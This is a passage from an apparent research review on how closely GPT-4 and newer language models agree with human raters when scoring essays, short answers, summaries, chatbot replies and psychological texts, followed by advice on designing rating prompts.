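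Hardy used a regression to relate these values to features of the questions and the models, allowing for differences between studies and training methods. Hardy found no relationship between how consistently people scored a question and how well models did on it. The estimated effect of human agreement on model agreement was zero, but with only ten questions the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. The result is a good reason not to assume that a task is safe for GPT-4 because teachers find it easy, but it does not prove that difficulty for teachers and difficulty for models are unrelated.

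The clearest example is a question that asked pupils to name one trait of Rose, a character in a story, based on her conversations with two other characters, and to support it with a detail from the text. Human scorers agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of 0.968, the highest for any of the ten questions. The best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 only 0.495. When Hardy repeated some of the experiments, the models often accepted answers such as "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a passing emotion or an action rather than a trait. More detailed instructions, the full story and a request to reason step by step made little difference, although Hardy describes these trials as anecdotal.

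Models also agreed less with people on the reading questions overall than on the science questions. Hardy attributes this to how language models learn, since a program trained to continue text may match the wording of an answer without working out whether the child understood the story. The regression can't establish that explanation, because reading and science questions also differ in other ways.

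Hardy compared GPT-style models with encoders, an older and usually smaller kind of language model that reads a whole text at once and assigns it a label. The GPT-style models agreed less with human raters. The abstract gives the difference as 0.37, but that figure comes from a regression on a transformed scale. For an encoder with a QWK of 0.75, it corresponds to a GPT-style model at about 0.52, a difference of 0.23. Hardy also warns readers to rely on the direction of the effects and not on their size. Encoders can score answers only after training on answers that people have scored, while most GPT-4 users just write a prompt. Hardy's analysis tries to allow for this, but the type of model and the training go together so often that their effects are hard to separate.

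Training seems to matter a great deal. According to Hardy, even the best results from prompting GPT-4 on this dataset were worse than the baseline from a 2012 competition. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reports a similar result for essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. GPT-3.5 with extra training on such essays reached a QWK of 0.78 and clearly outperformed GPT-4 without that training.

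Hardy also found strong evidence of selective reporting. Of the 75 studies that tested a modern language model on the dataset, 65 either did not report QWK, the dataset's standard measure, or left out some of the ten questions. No study that left out questions kept only the ones on which models do badly. Some of the remaining values seemed too low. Hardy dropped one study's results for one question because they looked like random scores, probably because the researchers had matched the model's scores to the wrong answers. He could not reproduce those results with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A QWK near zero may therefore reflect a data-processing mistake rather than a failure of the model.

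### What separates high from low results

Li and colleagues noticed that agreement tended to be higher when studies used standard public datasets and when the prompt contained a detailed rubric and example essays. They present these as impressions because the studies differed in too many ways to test them properly.

Public datasets may make it easier for GPT-4 to match human scores. Testing organizations often train and monitor their raters, so the human scores are less noisy than a single busy teacher's. The model may also have seen the texts and even the scores during training, which Rangel and Davalos could not rule out for their data. But a public dataset does not guarantee close agreement, as the short-answer results show.

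The evidence for detailed rubrics is also mixed. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, GPT-5 reached a QWK of 0.831 on school science answers, with prompts that included answer keys and specified the scientific concepts each answer should contain. But Lundgren's grading criteria did not improve exact agreement, and the dental question with the longer rubric produced the worse result. A rubric may help more when it specifies which content to look for than when it describes general qualities such as rigor, but none of these studies tested this directly.

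A wide range of quality raises QWK for purely statistical reasons, and Yancey and colleagues chose their essays so that all six levels were well represented. Very good and very bad texts may also be easier for a model to score. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) studied 304 answers by Israeli high school students to two biology questions. An expert had checked each answer for ten elements of a complete explanation. GPT-4o and newer models nearly always came within one element of the expert's judgment on answers with none or all of the elements, but they did much worse on answers that were partly right. With only two examples in the prompt, GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on three or more elements, on average, when the answer contained four to six of them.

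A second human expert had no such trouble with answers in the middle of the range, so those answers were not simply ambiguous. This matters because teachers most need to identify the students who partly understand a topic. It also means a study with many blank and perfect answers will make a model look better than it would in an ordinary class.

The range of marks is not the whole explanation, because Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread of the three British universities but the lowest agreement. The best method there reached a QWK of 0.345, compared with 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.616 at Cambridge. The assignments, rubrics and marking habits also differed between the universities, and we can't tell from the study which of these was responsible.

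Essay length may explain some of the remaining variation. Rangel and Davalos tested models on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Human scores rose steeply with length, while model scores rose much less. Across the seven essay topics, the median model's QWK ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, and it was highest where human scores depended least on length. This pattern is only suggestive because it rests on seven topics. It also doesn't show whether human or model scores better reflect essay quality, since longer essays may or may not be better developed.

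A higher QWK does not always mean that a system is closer to human performance, because human raters agree more on some sets of essays than on others. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports QWKs of 0.638 and 0.663 for a prompted system on two essay topics from the original ASAP competition, both above the agreement between the human raters. GPT-4's QWK of 0.81 on the Duolingo essays is higher, but it is below the agreement between human raters on those essays. Human agreement is also not an upper limit on a system's QWK. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) reports a QWK of 0.803 for a trained encoder on another ASAP topic, compared with 0.721 between the human raters.

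### Whether newer models agree better

Several 2026 studies help show whether stronger models have closed the gap. In the most direct comparison, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same biology answers and the same number of examples, and GPT-5.2 did no better. The second human expert came closest to the first, followed by encoders trained on 669 students' answers, and then by the prompted models. The researchers reused prompts written for GPT-4o, which may have put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage.

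Progress also looks slight on the ASAP-SAS short answers. *TeachGrade* (2026) presents a method that gives the model evidence from teachers' grading, which raised QWK from 0.53 to 0.55 against one set of human scores and from 0.51 to 0.53 against the other. In Hardy's collection, the study devoted to GPT-4 had a typical QWK of 0.63 on the same dataset. The two studies used different samples and ways of averaging, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a large improvement.

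The British study used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and no model was best at all three universities. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge, 0.609, but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. Its rank correlation with the Cambridge marks, 0.67, is within the 0.47 to 0.93 range that earlier studies found between pairs of human markers on comparable work. At the other two universities, the models' correlations were near the bottom of that range or below it.

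Rangel and Davalos tested 18 current open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the ASAP 2.0 essays. QWK ranged from 0.27 to 0.60, compared with 0.745 between human raters. Newer versions were not reliably better than older ones from the same developer. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 0.60 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.50. The researchers gave every model the same prompt, which contained the official rubric but no example essays, so another prompt might have changed the ranking.

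Rangel and Davalos also ran four of Anthropic's models on the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748, about the same as the human raters, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. These are the best results in the study, but Fable 5.1's 95% interval (0.59 to 0.85) overlaps those of the best open-weight models on the same essays, so the apparent lead could be due to chance. They did not test GPT-4, so their study doesn't measure how much better Fable 5.1 is than GPT-4 was on these essays.

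## How close GPT-4 came on summaries, chatbot replies and social science texts

GPT-4's reputation as a judge comes more from two 2023 studies in which it rated machine-written text than from work on essays. Zheng and colleagues found that it agreed with people about chatbot replies as often as people agreed with each other. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) found that its ratings of news summaries were closer to human ratings than those of any earlier automatic method. Both studies used the original GPT-4. Psychologists soon had GPT-4 and related models rate emotions, moral judgments and impressions of writers, with more mixed results.

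### Chatbot replies

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, known as MT-Bench, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. Six language models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. They cast about 3,000 votes, each for one answer or a tie. The researchers measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on the same question.

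If reversing the order of two answers changed GPT-4's verdict, the researchers recorded a tie. They then calculated agreement twice, once counting ties as a third possible verdict and once using only comparisons where neither judge chose a tie.

| Judges | Ties counted (first / second part) | Ties dropped (first / second part) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% / 66% | 85% / 85% |
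| GPT-4 scoring each answer separately, and a person | 60% / 59% | 85% / 84% |
| Two people | 63% / 67% | 81% / 82% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 33% | 50% |

The abstract's figure of "over 80% agreement" excludes ties. With ties included, agreement is about two thirds, so someone who reads only the abstract will expect fewer disagreements than there were. The main conclusion holds either way, at least when GPT-4 compares pairs, because it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

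Dropping ties removes about a third of the comparisons, including most of the difficult ones. The published percentages and vote counts imply that when at least one of two judges chose a tie, the two agreed only about 30% of the time, whether they were GPT-4 and a person or two people. A developer comparing two similar chatbots will see many such cases.

Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. Zheng and colleagues repeated the analysis on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots. Without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time and GPT-4 87%. With ties, the figures were 54% and 64%. GPT-3.5 changed its verdict more often when the replies swapped places, so more of its verdicts counted as ties and were left out.

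The 85% also depends on which models the researchers compared. The six ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which is much weaker and wasn't trained as a chat assistant, so many pairs were easy to judge. GPT-4 and people agreed nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models but only about 70% of the time on the most similar ones, where guessing would give 50%.

When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But people might also have found a fluent explanation of the opposite choice reasonable, so this result is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right.

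MT-Bench was also the source of the expert preferences on which GPT-4o later failed Calderon and colleagues' replacement test.

### News summaries

Liu and colleagues used SummEval, the collection of machine-written news summaries that Elangovan and colleagues later reanalyzed. People had rated the summaries on four criteria: coherence (how well the sentences build on each other), consistency (whether the summary is faithful to the article), fluency (the quality of the language) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). The prompt described the task and defined one criterion. GPT-4 wrote a list of evaluation steps, which the researchers added to the prompt, and then scored each summary. The researchers sampled 20 scores per summary and averaged them.

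The table compares GPT-4's results with those of three other methods. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, UniEval is a smaller language model built to evaluate text, and GPT-3.5 used the same method as GPT-4. The values are Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Criterion | ROUGE-1 | UniEval | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.167 | 0.575 | 0.440 | 0.582 |
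| Consistency | 0.160 | 0.446 | 0.386 | 0.507 |
| Fluency | 0.115 | 0.449 | 0.424 | 0.455 |
| Relevance | 0.326 | 0.426 | 0.385 | 0.547 |

The paper gives GPT-4's average as 0.514, but the four values in its table average 0.523. It also describes GPT-4's improvement over earlier methods as large, which is true for ROUGE-1 but only partly true for UniEval. GPT-4 was clearly better than UniEval on relevance and somewhat better on consistency, but the difference on coherence and fluency was less than 0.01. A rater can judge coherence and fluency mostly from the summary alone, but has to compare it with the article to judge relevance and consistency. GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from reading the article better, though the study didn't test this.

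Results on other data fit this explanation fairly well. On QAGS, which tests only whether summaries are faithful to their articles, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.69 for one set of summaries and 0.54 for a second set that reworded the articles more freely. BARTScore, an older method, did as well as GPT-4 on the first set but fell to 0.16 on the second. On a set of dialogue replies, GPT-4's average correlation with people was 0.588, barely above GPT-3.5's 0.585.

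A correlation of about 0.5 still leaves a lot of disagreement. Some of it is noise in the human ratings, since Elangovan and colleagues found a higher correlation for relevance on the summaries to which all three experts gave the same score. GPT-4o also failed the replacement test on SummEval.

Liu and colleagues used a dataset that paired summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores, even among the pairs where human judges had preferred the freelance writer's version. They suggest that GPT-4 may favor machine-written text because it applies the same criteria when it writes and when it rates. But the human judges barely agreed on these pairs (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so their preferences are a poor standard. The result doesn't establish a bias, but it is a good reason to check for one before using GPT-4 to compare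 human and machine writing.

### Replies from a simulated client

A more recent study shows how GPT-4 can go wrong when it rates text from a conversation. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) studied a chatbot that plays a client so that students can practice online counseling. One client is a woman who has stopped using cannabis while her husband continues. GPT-4 Turbo and three people rated 164 of the chatbot's replies, following almost the same instructions. They rated each reply's fit with the conversation, and then its fit with the client's character, as good, moderate or poor.

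GPT-4 Turbo rated 50 replies as a poor fit with the conversation, while the three human raters gave that rating to 4, 4 and 13. It rated 40 as a poor fit with the character, compared with 2, 4 and 14 for the human raters. More than half of the replies it rated as poor came from test cases in which the counselor behaved strangely, for instance by insulting the client, giving unethical advice or asking what the longest river in the world is. In its explanations, GPT-4 Turbo mostly criticized the counselor, although its instructions were to judge only the client's reply. In an earlier study without these cases, GPT-4 and the human raters largely agreed.

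Rudolph and colleagues took the replies that at least one of two raters had called good and measured agreement as the share that both had called good. When raters judged whether replies fit the conversation, this share was above 87% for every pair of people, but at most 69% for GPT-4 Turbo and a person. Much of this gap follows from how often each rater used the label, so it isn't clear evidence that people understood the task better. If everyone had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, the share would have been 77% to 85% for two people and 62% to 67% for GPT-4 Turbo and a person.

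The study therefore shows convincingly that GPT-4 Turbo was too severe when the counselor misbehaved. It provides weaker evidence on whether people could reliably identify the bad replies, because they found so few. A user can catch this kind of error by reading some of the model's explanations, which takes little time and doesn't require human scores.

### Emotions in other people's stories

Most rating studies use the opinions of other readers as the human benchmark. Ruder and colleagues had a better one, the writers' own ratings. The people who wrote the descriptions of emotional events had also rated their experience on 21 appraisals from 1 to 5, such as how sudden the event was, how pleasant it was, and how far they had caused it. Five other people then read each description and guessed the writer's ratings. GPT-4 (the gpt-4-0613 snapshot) did the same for all 1,200 descriptions, so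 the researchers could check whether its guesses or the readers' guesses were closer to the writers' ratings.

Ruder and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between a guess and the writer's own rating. A single run of GPT-4 had an average RMSE of 1.45, compared with 1.57 for a single human reader, and GPT-4 had the lower error on all 21 appraisals. A smaller language model trained on this kind of data had reached 1.40 in earlier work. GPT-4's ratings were also cheaper, at about €200 for more than 14,000 sets, whereas the original researchers had spent £2,188 on 6,000 sets from human readers.

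However, an error of 1.45 is large on a five-point scale. If the writers had used all five points equally often, answering 3 every time would have given an RMSE of 1.41. The writers' real ratings were surely less evenly spread, and a rater with a high RMSE can still rank events well. But being more accurate than one reader is an easy standard to meet here, because one reader is not very accurate.

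The task is hard partly because the descriptions often contain too little information. About 800 of the 1,200 were at most 100 characters long. GPT-4 and human readers both made smaller errors on longer descriptions, though the improvement leveled off at about 400 to 500 characters. Both were also more accurate on some appraisals than on others. GPT-4's error was 1.11 for pleasantness but 1.65 for whether the writer had accepted the consequences of the event, something a short description may not mention.

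Ruder and colleagues also took a majority vote of the five human readers and of five GPT-4 answers. This reduced the error to 0.99 for the readers and 1.12 for GPT-4. The drop for GPT-4 is puzzling. The single answers used for the vote had an average error of 1.61, and in a separate check, two runs of GPT-4 differed from each other by an RMSE of only 0.61. Averaging five answers that differ so little would reduce the error only to about 1.56, and a majority vote should give a similar result. The answers used for the vote came from a slightly different prompt and may have varied more, but ties were rare (9%), which suggests that they mostly agreed. Until someone explains the drop, the comparison between one run and one reader is the safer result.

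Other studies in psychology compare GPT-4 with older software instead of people. Ruder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rathje and colleagues, which found GPT-4 better than vocabulary-based methods at rating several psychological constructs. These methods look for words from a prepared list, so they can easily miss a negation or a joke. The finding is a good reason to use GPT-4 instead of a word list, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 can replace human readers.

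### Matching the average without matching people

Close agreement with average human ratings can come from very simple judgments. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and altered the meaning of each by changing a few words. In "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", for example, "shame" became "shave". The 374 participants rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers also gave both versions to four language models. One was GPT-4o-mini, which their tables call "GPT-4", but they did not test the original GPT-4.

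GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.99 on the original scenarios but only 0.53 on the reworded ones. Rewording the scenarios moved the human averages by 2.20 points on average, but moved GPT-4o-mini's ratings by only 0.42.

| Change in the scenario | Human average | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
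| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models respond more to similar wording than to similar meaning. This fits GPT-4o-mini's ratings well, but the ratings from Llama 3.1 and a version of it trained on data from psychology experiments changed by 1.18 and 1.25 points, so the problem is less severe in some models. Some of the new scenarios are also bizarre, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. Few people will need ratings of such texts, but a rater that doesn't distinguish "wrongfully" from "rightfully" could make serious mistakes on ordinary ones.

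A correlation of 0.99 was easy to reach on the original scenarios because every one was clearly good or clearly bad, with no human average between −1.9 and 2.3. A rater who gave +4 to every good deed and −4 to every bad one would also correlate at 0.99 with the human averages in the published table. Only the reworded scenarios could test whether a model made finer moral distinctions, because many of their human averages were near the middle of the scale.

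Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, found the same weakness in a study that did include the original GPT-4. They wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". 217 people in the UK rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, and guessed the writer's age. Each tweet received about 22 human ratings per question, and the researchers asked each of 12 models the same number of times.

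When GPT-4 received both versions of a tweet together, as the participants had, its average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the participants'. But Nguyen and Rosseel calculated that a program could reach 0.72 just by rating unusual spellings very low and standard ones very high. They therefore also measured how much the unusual spelling changed each tweet's rating. On this harder measure, the program's correlation fell to about zero and GPT-4's to 0.46. GPT-4's ratings evidently captured more than the difference between standard and unusual spelling, but much less than the 0.81 suggests.

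People also disagreed more about some tweets than others. Nearly all participants found "See you 2morrow" informal, with an average rating of 10.7 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 11.1. A misspelled tweet, "It will certianly help", averaged 34.8 with a standard deviation of 21.4, perhaps because some readers saw a careless writer and others saw a formal sentence with a typo. The models' ratings tended only slightly to vary more on the tweets people disagreed about. The correlation between the standard deviations of the human and model ratings was 0.29 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for GPT-5, a much newer model. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because 22 ratings give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but this is unlikely to explain values so low.

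A model can match the average rating without reflecting how much raters disagree. Suppose ten people rate two texts from 1 to 5. All ten give the first text a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5, so both texts average 3. A model that rates both texts 3 matches the averages exactly, even though nobody gave the second text a 3. Comparing the model only with averages won't reveal this, however many texts the study includes.

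The personal noise in human ratings may also explain why GPT-4 did better than individual readers in the study of emotions. A model that reproduces only what readers generally think avoids this noise, even if it interprets the events no better than they do. Combining the ratings of a panel of readers also cancels out much of the noise. Consistent with this, Ruder and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat one person but not five, although their majority-vote figures are uncertain.

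Running the model more often does not fix the problem. Nguyen and Rosseel point out that asking one model 22 times is more like asking one person 22 times than asking 22 people. The repeated ratings also vary too little. The average standard deviation for formality was 17.4 among people, 9.3 for GPT-4o and 6.7 for GPT-5. A researcher who treated these ratings as a sample of readers would greatly underestimate how much readers differ, and would often be wrong about which texts divide them.

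As alternatives, Nguyen and Rosseel suggest giving the model descriptions of different participants or asking it to predict the whole distribution of human ratings, but they tested neither. Participant descriptions may not be enough. Schröder and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to reproduce the variety of human answers even when told to answer as different people.

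## Writing the rating prompt

GPT-4's agreement with human raters depended partly on the prompt. On the Duolingo essays, it did no better than a character count until the prompt included scored examples. Most other changes to the prompt made less difference, and some that clearly helped GPT-3.5 did little for GPT-4.

### A specimen prompt and its faults

The prompt in *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, the Passau study of macroeconomics answers, has most of the elements that other researchers have tested. The table shows an abridged English translation of the original German prompt.

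| Element | Content | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Role | GPT-4 is a professor of macroeconomics who has set the question | The team added this because early ratings were too lenient |
| Task | Evaluate content and style against the sample solution and suggest improvements | Combines rating with feedback to the student |
| Model answer | A sample solution worth five stars on both criteria | Shows only the top of the scale |
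| Tone | Be honest and motivating, and address the student directly | Serves the feedback, not the rating |
| Steps | Comment on content, then on style, then give the stars | The stars can depend on the comments |
| Scale | One star is very poor and five stars are very good | Leaves two, three and four stars undefined |
| Format | At most two sentences per comment, and the number of stars repeated as a numeral | Makes the scores easy to extract |

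The team reached this version of the prompt by fixing faults as they appeared. They settled the format of the replies, and they added the role and spelled out the criteria to make the ratings stricter. They shortened the prompt because long requests led to more outages. They stopped sending identical answers in the same batch because this had mixed up the inputs or produced uniform results.

The paper lists these fixes but gives no effect size for any of them, so readers can't tell whether the role or the clearer criteria made GPT-4 stricter. The final prompt asks for motivating feedback before the stars. Writing encouragement first may make GPT-4 score more generously, but the team did not test for this.

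### Role and task

There is little evidence that giving the model a role improves its ratings, although a role should steer it towards the standards of the person it imitates. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) tested two additions to a GPT-3.5 prompt, one asking the model to act as a human annotator and the other asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when the prompt asked only for a score, but neither did when it also asked for an explanation. A user should therefore test a role before adopting it.

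A task description tells the model what the text is and what the score is for. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* (2026) suggests that leaving it out can lower agreement with human raters. GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence using a rubric, scored examples and repeated scoring, and reached a kappa of 0.731 to 0.754 with human raters. When the researchers removed the context from the prompts and stopped human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051, which is no better than chance. Because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from the prompt.

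Some prompts also list steps for the model to follow, like the ones GPT-4 wrote for itself in Liu and colleagues' study of news summaries. Chiang and Lee noticed that adding the steps in that study often changed GPT-4's correlations with human ratings by less than 0.02. In their own tests with GPT-3.5, the steps raised the correlation for coherence from 0.34 to 0.45 but lowered it for fluency from 0.36 to 0.32. They point out that such steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

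### The rubric

A "three" has no fixed meaning, so a rubric should describe what earns each score, but it doesn't have to be long. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and three models from other developers score 12,100 TOEFL essays. The prompt contained the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word version, or only an instruction to use a scale from 0 to 5.

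GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts significantly better with either rubric than with none, but the long rubric was no better than the short one. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 gained less than 0.01 in QWK from the long version. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse the more detail it received, because its scores rose further above the experts'. The short rubric still described every score; a 3, for example, "covers the topic but lacks depth or clarity".

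The study may understate the value of detail. The experts' published ratings had only three levels, so Yoshida reduced the models' scores to three. A rubric that helped a model tell a 4 from a 5 would therefore have shown no benefit. The prompt also had a small mistake in it, because it mentioned expert-rated samples for the model to consult but contained none. Yoshida had adapted it from the Duolingo study, which did supply examples, and mistakes like this are easy to make when reusing a prompt.

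In that study, Yancey and colleagues found that a detailed rubric helped the original GPT-4 a lot when the prompt had no examples, but hardly at all once it had one example per category. GPT-4 could already recite the CEFR's descriptions of its levels. The researchers still had to define the two categories for unscorable responses, which the models otherwise applied much too broadly. A teacher's own marking scheme is more like these two categories than like the CEFR, because the model can't have learned it in training.

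The structure of the rubric also affects the ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of 12 models that did not include GPT-4, compared a rubric with five separate criteria to one with a single overall score. Switching rubrics on the same essays made some models harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

### Scored examples and model answers

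Scored examples show the model how human raters distinguish one score from the next. GPT-4 put most of the Duolingo essays in the two middle levels, B1 and B2, when it had no examples, but used the whole scale when given one per category. Further examples brought no significant improvement, and GPT-3.5 improved little with any number of them. Yancey and colleagues sensibly used only examples that two researchers had rated the same, to avoid teaching the model a disputed score.

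Li and colleagues cite a more dramatic case in their review. In *Investigating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Reflective Assessment Methods*, Masikisiki, Marivate and Hlophe (2023) used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to score reflective essays by third-year medical students from 1 to 4. With a prompt that described each score, its kappa with the human markers was 0.14. Adding sample essays with different scores raised kappa to 0.53 and lowered the mean squared error from 0.63 to 0.35.

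The direction of this change is plausible, but the study is too weak to establish its size. If about a third of the scores would match by chance, a kappa of 0.53 on only 17 essays has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. An educator had modified four of the essays to exemplify particular scores. If these four were the examples in the prompt, the prompt gave ChatGPT the correct scores for almost a quarter of the test. The longer prompt sometimes produced a request for more information instead of a score, so the researchers had to try several times. For Google's Bard, kappa rose from −0.10 to 0.32, but squared error also increased, and the paper reports an impossible correlation of 1.59.

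Scored examples don't always help. Hardy cites a 2024 study by Chamieh and colleagues in which more examples did not improve any GPT model's scoring of short answers and often made it worse. This may be because essays at the same level resemble each other even when their topics differ, while a short answer can be right or wrong in ways that a few examples don't cover.

A model answer instead supplies facts that GPT-4 might otherwise get wrong. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to mathematics questions, it failed in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a model answer. The benefit is less certain for questions with many acceptable answers. Jiang and Bosch gave GPT-4 Turbo different combinations of correct answers and scored examples for rating the ASAP-SAS short answers. Hardy calculated that even their best result fell short of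 human agreement by 1.52 times as much as the 2012 baseline did.

The Passau prompt included a sample solution labeled as worth five stars, which served as both a model answer and a scored example. But GPT-4 had no weaker example to show how far an answer could depart from the sample solution before losing a star.

### Comments before or after the score

The model can base its score on its comments only if it writes the comments first. Chiang and Lee nevertheless found that GPT-3.5's ratings correlated better with human ratings when it wrote both, in either order, than when it gave only a score. They suggest that a model prompted to explain its rating gives one that is easier to explain.

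The effect was much smaller for GPT-4. In *Automated Evaluation of Written Discourse Coherence Using GPT-4*, Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein (2023) had it rate the coherence of short essays from the Duolingo test, using a prompt with a rubric and an example for each of the six scores. Comments raised QWK by 0.03 to 0.04, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Yancey and colleagues similarly found that comments helped only when the prompt had no scored examples.

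| Study and model | Measure | Score only | Score, then comments | Comments, then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Lee, GPT-3.5 | Correlation with human ratings of summaries' coherence | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Naismith and colleagues, GPT-4 | QWK for essays' coherence | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| *Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o, most likely score | Accuracy in picking the better of two replies | 84.0% | Not tested | 85.1% |
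| *Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o, average score | Accuracy in picking the better of two replies | 88.0% | Not tested | 87.4% |

The last two rows come from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, which scored each reply separately on a scale from 1 to 9. It used either the model's most likely score or the probability-weighted average of all possible scores. Comments slightly improved GPT-4o's results with the most likely score and slightly worsened them with the average. Across all the models and both ways of scoring replies, leaving out the comments gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the average.

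Comments hurt the average because they concentrate the model's probabilities on fewer scores. On one set of replies, the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was equivalent to about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without comments and 0.3 with them. Once GPT-4o has written that a reply is vague, for example, it will probably give a low score, even if it could just as easily have written something more favorable. A user who plans to average over the probabilities should therefore ask for the score before any comments.

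Newer reasoning models work through a task in hidden text before they reply, so they do something like commenting first even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) varied the amount of this reasoning in scoring 900 conversations in which high school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Each criterion was either met or not met, and the benchmark was the majority verdict of three human raters.

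| Amount of reasoning | Kappa, GPT-5.4 | Kappa, GPT-5.4 Mini | Kappa, GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| Low | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| Medium | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| High | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 |

More reasoning improved accuracy on average across these and two Gemini models, but no single increase in reasoning produced a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4 gained from a little reasoning but almost nothing from more, and high effort raised the cost of 1,000 calls from $3.95 to $6.12. Nano without reasoning did nearly as well for $0.27. Frohn also cites another 2025 study by Yoshida, in which the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini scored TOEFL essays less accurately than GPT-4o-mini, partly because they were too generous. Since reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy, it is worth testing on the task at hand.

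Comments are still useful for finding faults in a prompt. Naismith and colleagues found that GPT-4 mentioned spelling in 43% of its comments when it disagreed with the human rater, but in only 30% when it agreed. They suspect it was too sensitive to spelling mistakes. GPT-4 gave the score before commenting, so the comments are a clue to why it disagreed, not a record of how it reached the score.

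### One call or several, and the output format

When a model gives several scores in one reply, the later ones can depend on the earlier ones. Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents this. In Sunkavalli's audit, separate calls roughly halved halo, the spillover of an overall impression into scores for separate criteria, but less halo does not necessarily mean that each score is closer to the human one. Separate calls also repeat the instructions and the text. Frohn used one call per criterion, and this repeated input made up about 80% of the price of a GPT-5.4 call without reasoning, so most of the cost recurs with each extra criterion.

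The wording of the line that asks for the score can change the score. Chiang and Lee compared a prompt ending in "score only" with one that asked an open question, such as how coherent the summary was on a given scale. GPT-3.5 mostly replied to both with just a number, but the open question raised the correlation for coherence from 0.34 to 0.46 and lowered the correlation for relevance from 0.35 to 0.32.

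A strict format makes scores easier to extract but doesn't guarantee that they are valid. Sunkavalli asked for the scores in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, and could extract them from every reply. Some scores were still invalid, such as 100 where only multiples of 40 were allowed, and Sunkavalli had to round them to the nearest permitted value. The audit also limited replies to 100 tokens, which is plenty for a few numbers but could cut off a reply before the score if comments come first.

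### Testing the wording by paraphrase

Two prompts for the same task can produce different scores. In an example from Hardy, ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the student as "White" and 0 when that one word was changed to "Black". Each version got only one reply, so the difference could also be ordinary variation between runs.

A paraphrase test can separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the variation between runs. The user rewords the prompt without changing the criteria, score descriptions or examples, and asks a colleague to check that the meaning is the same. The model then scores the same texts twice with the original prompt and once with the paraphrase, at the same settings. The two runs of the original show how much scores vary with identical wording.

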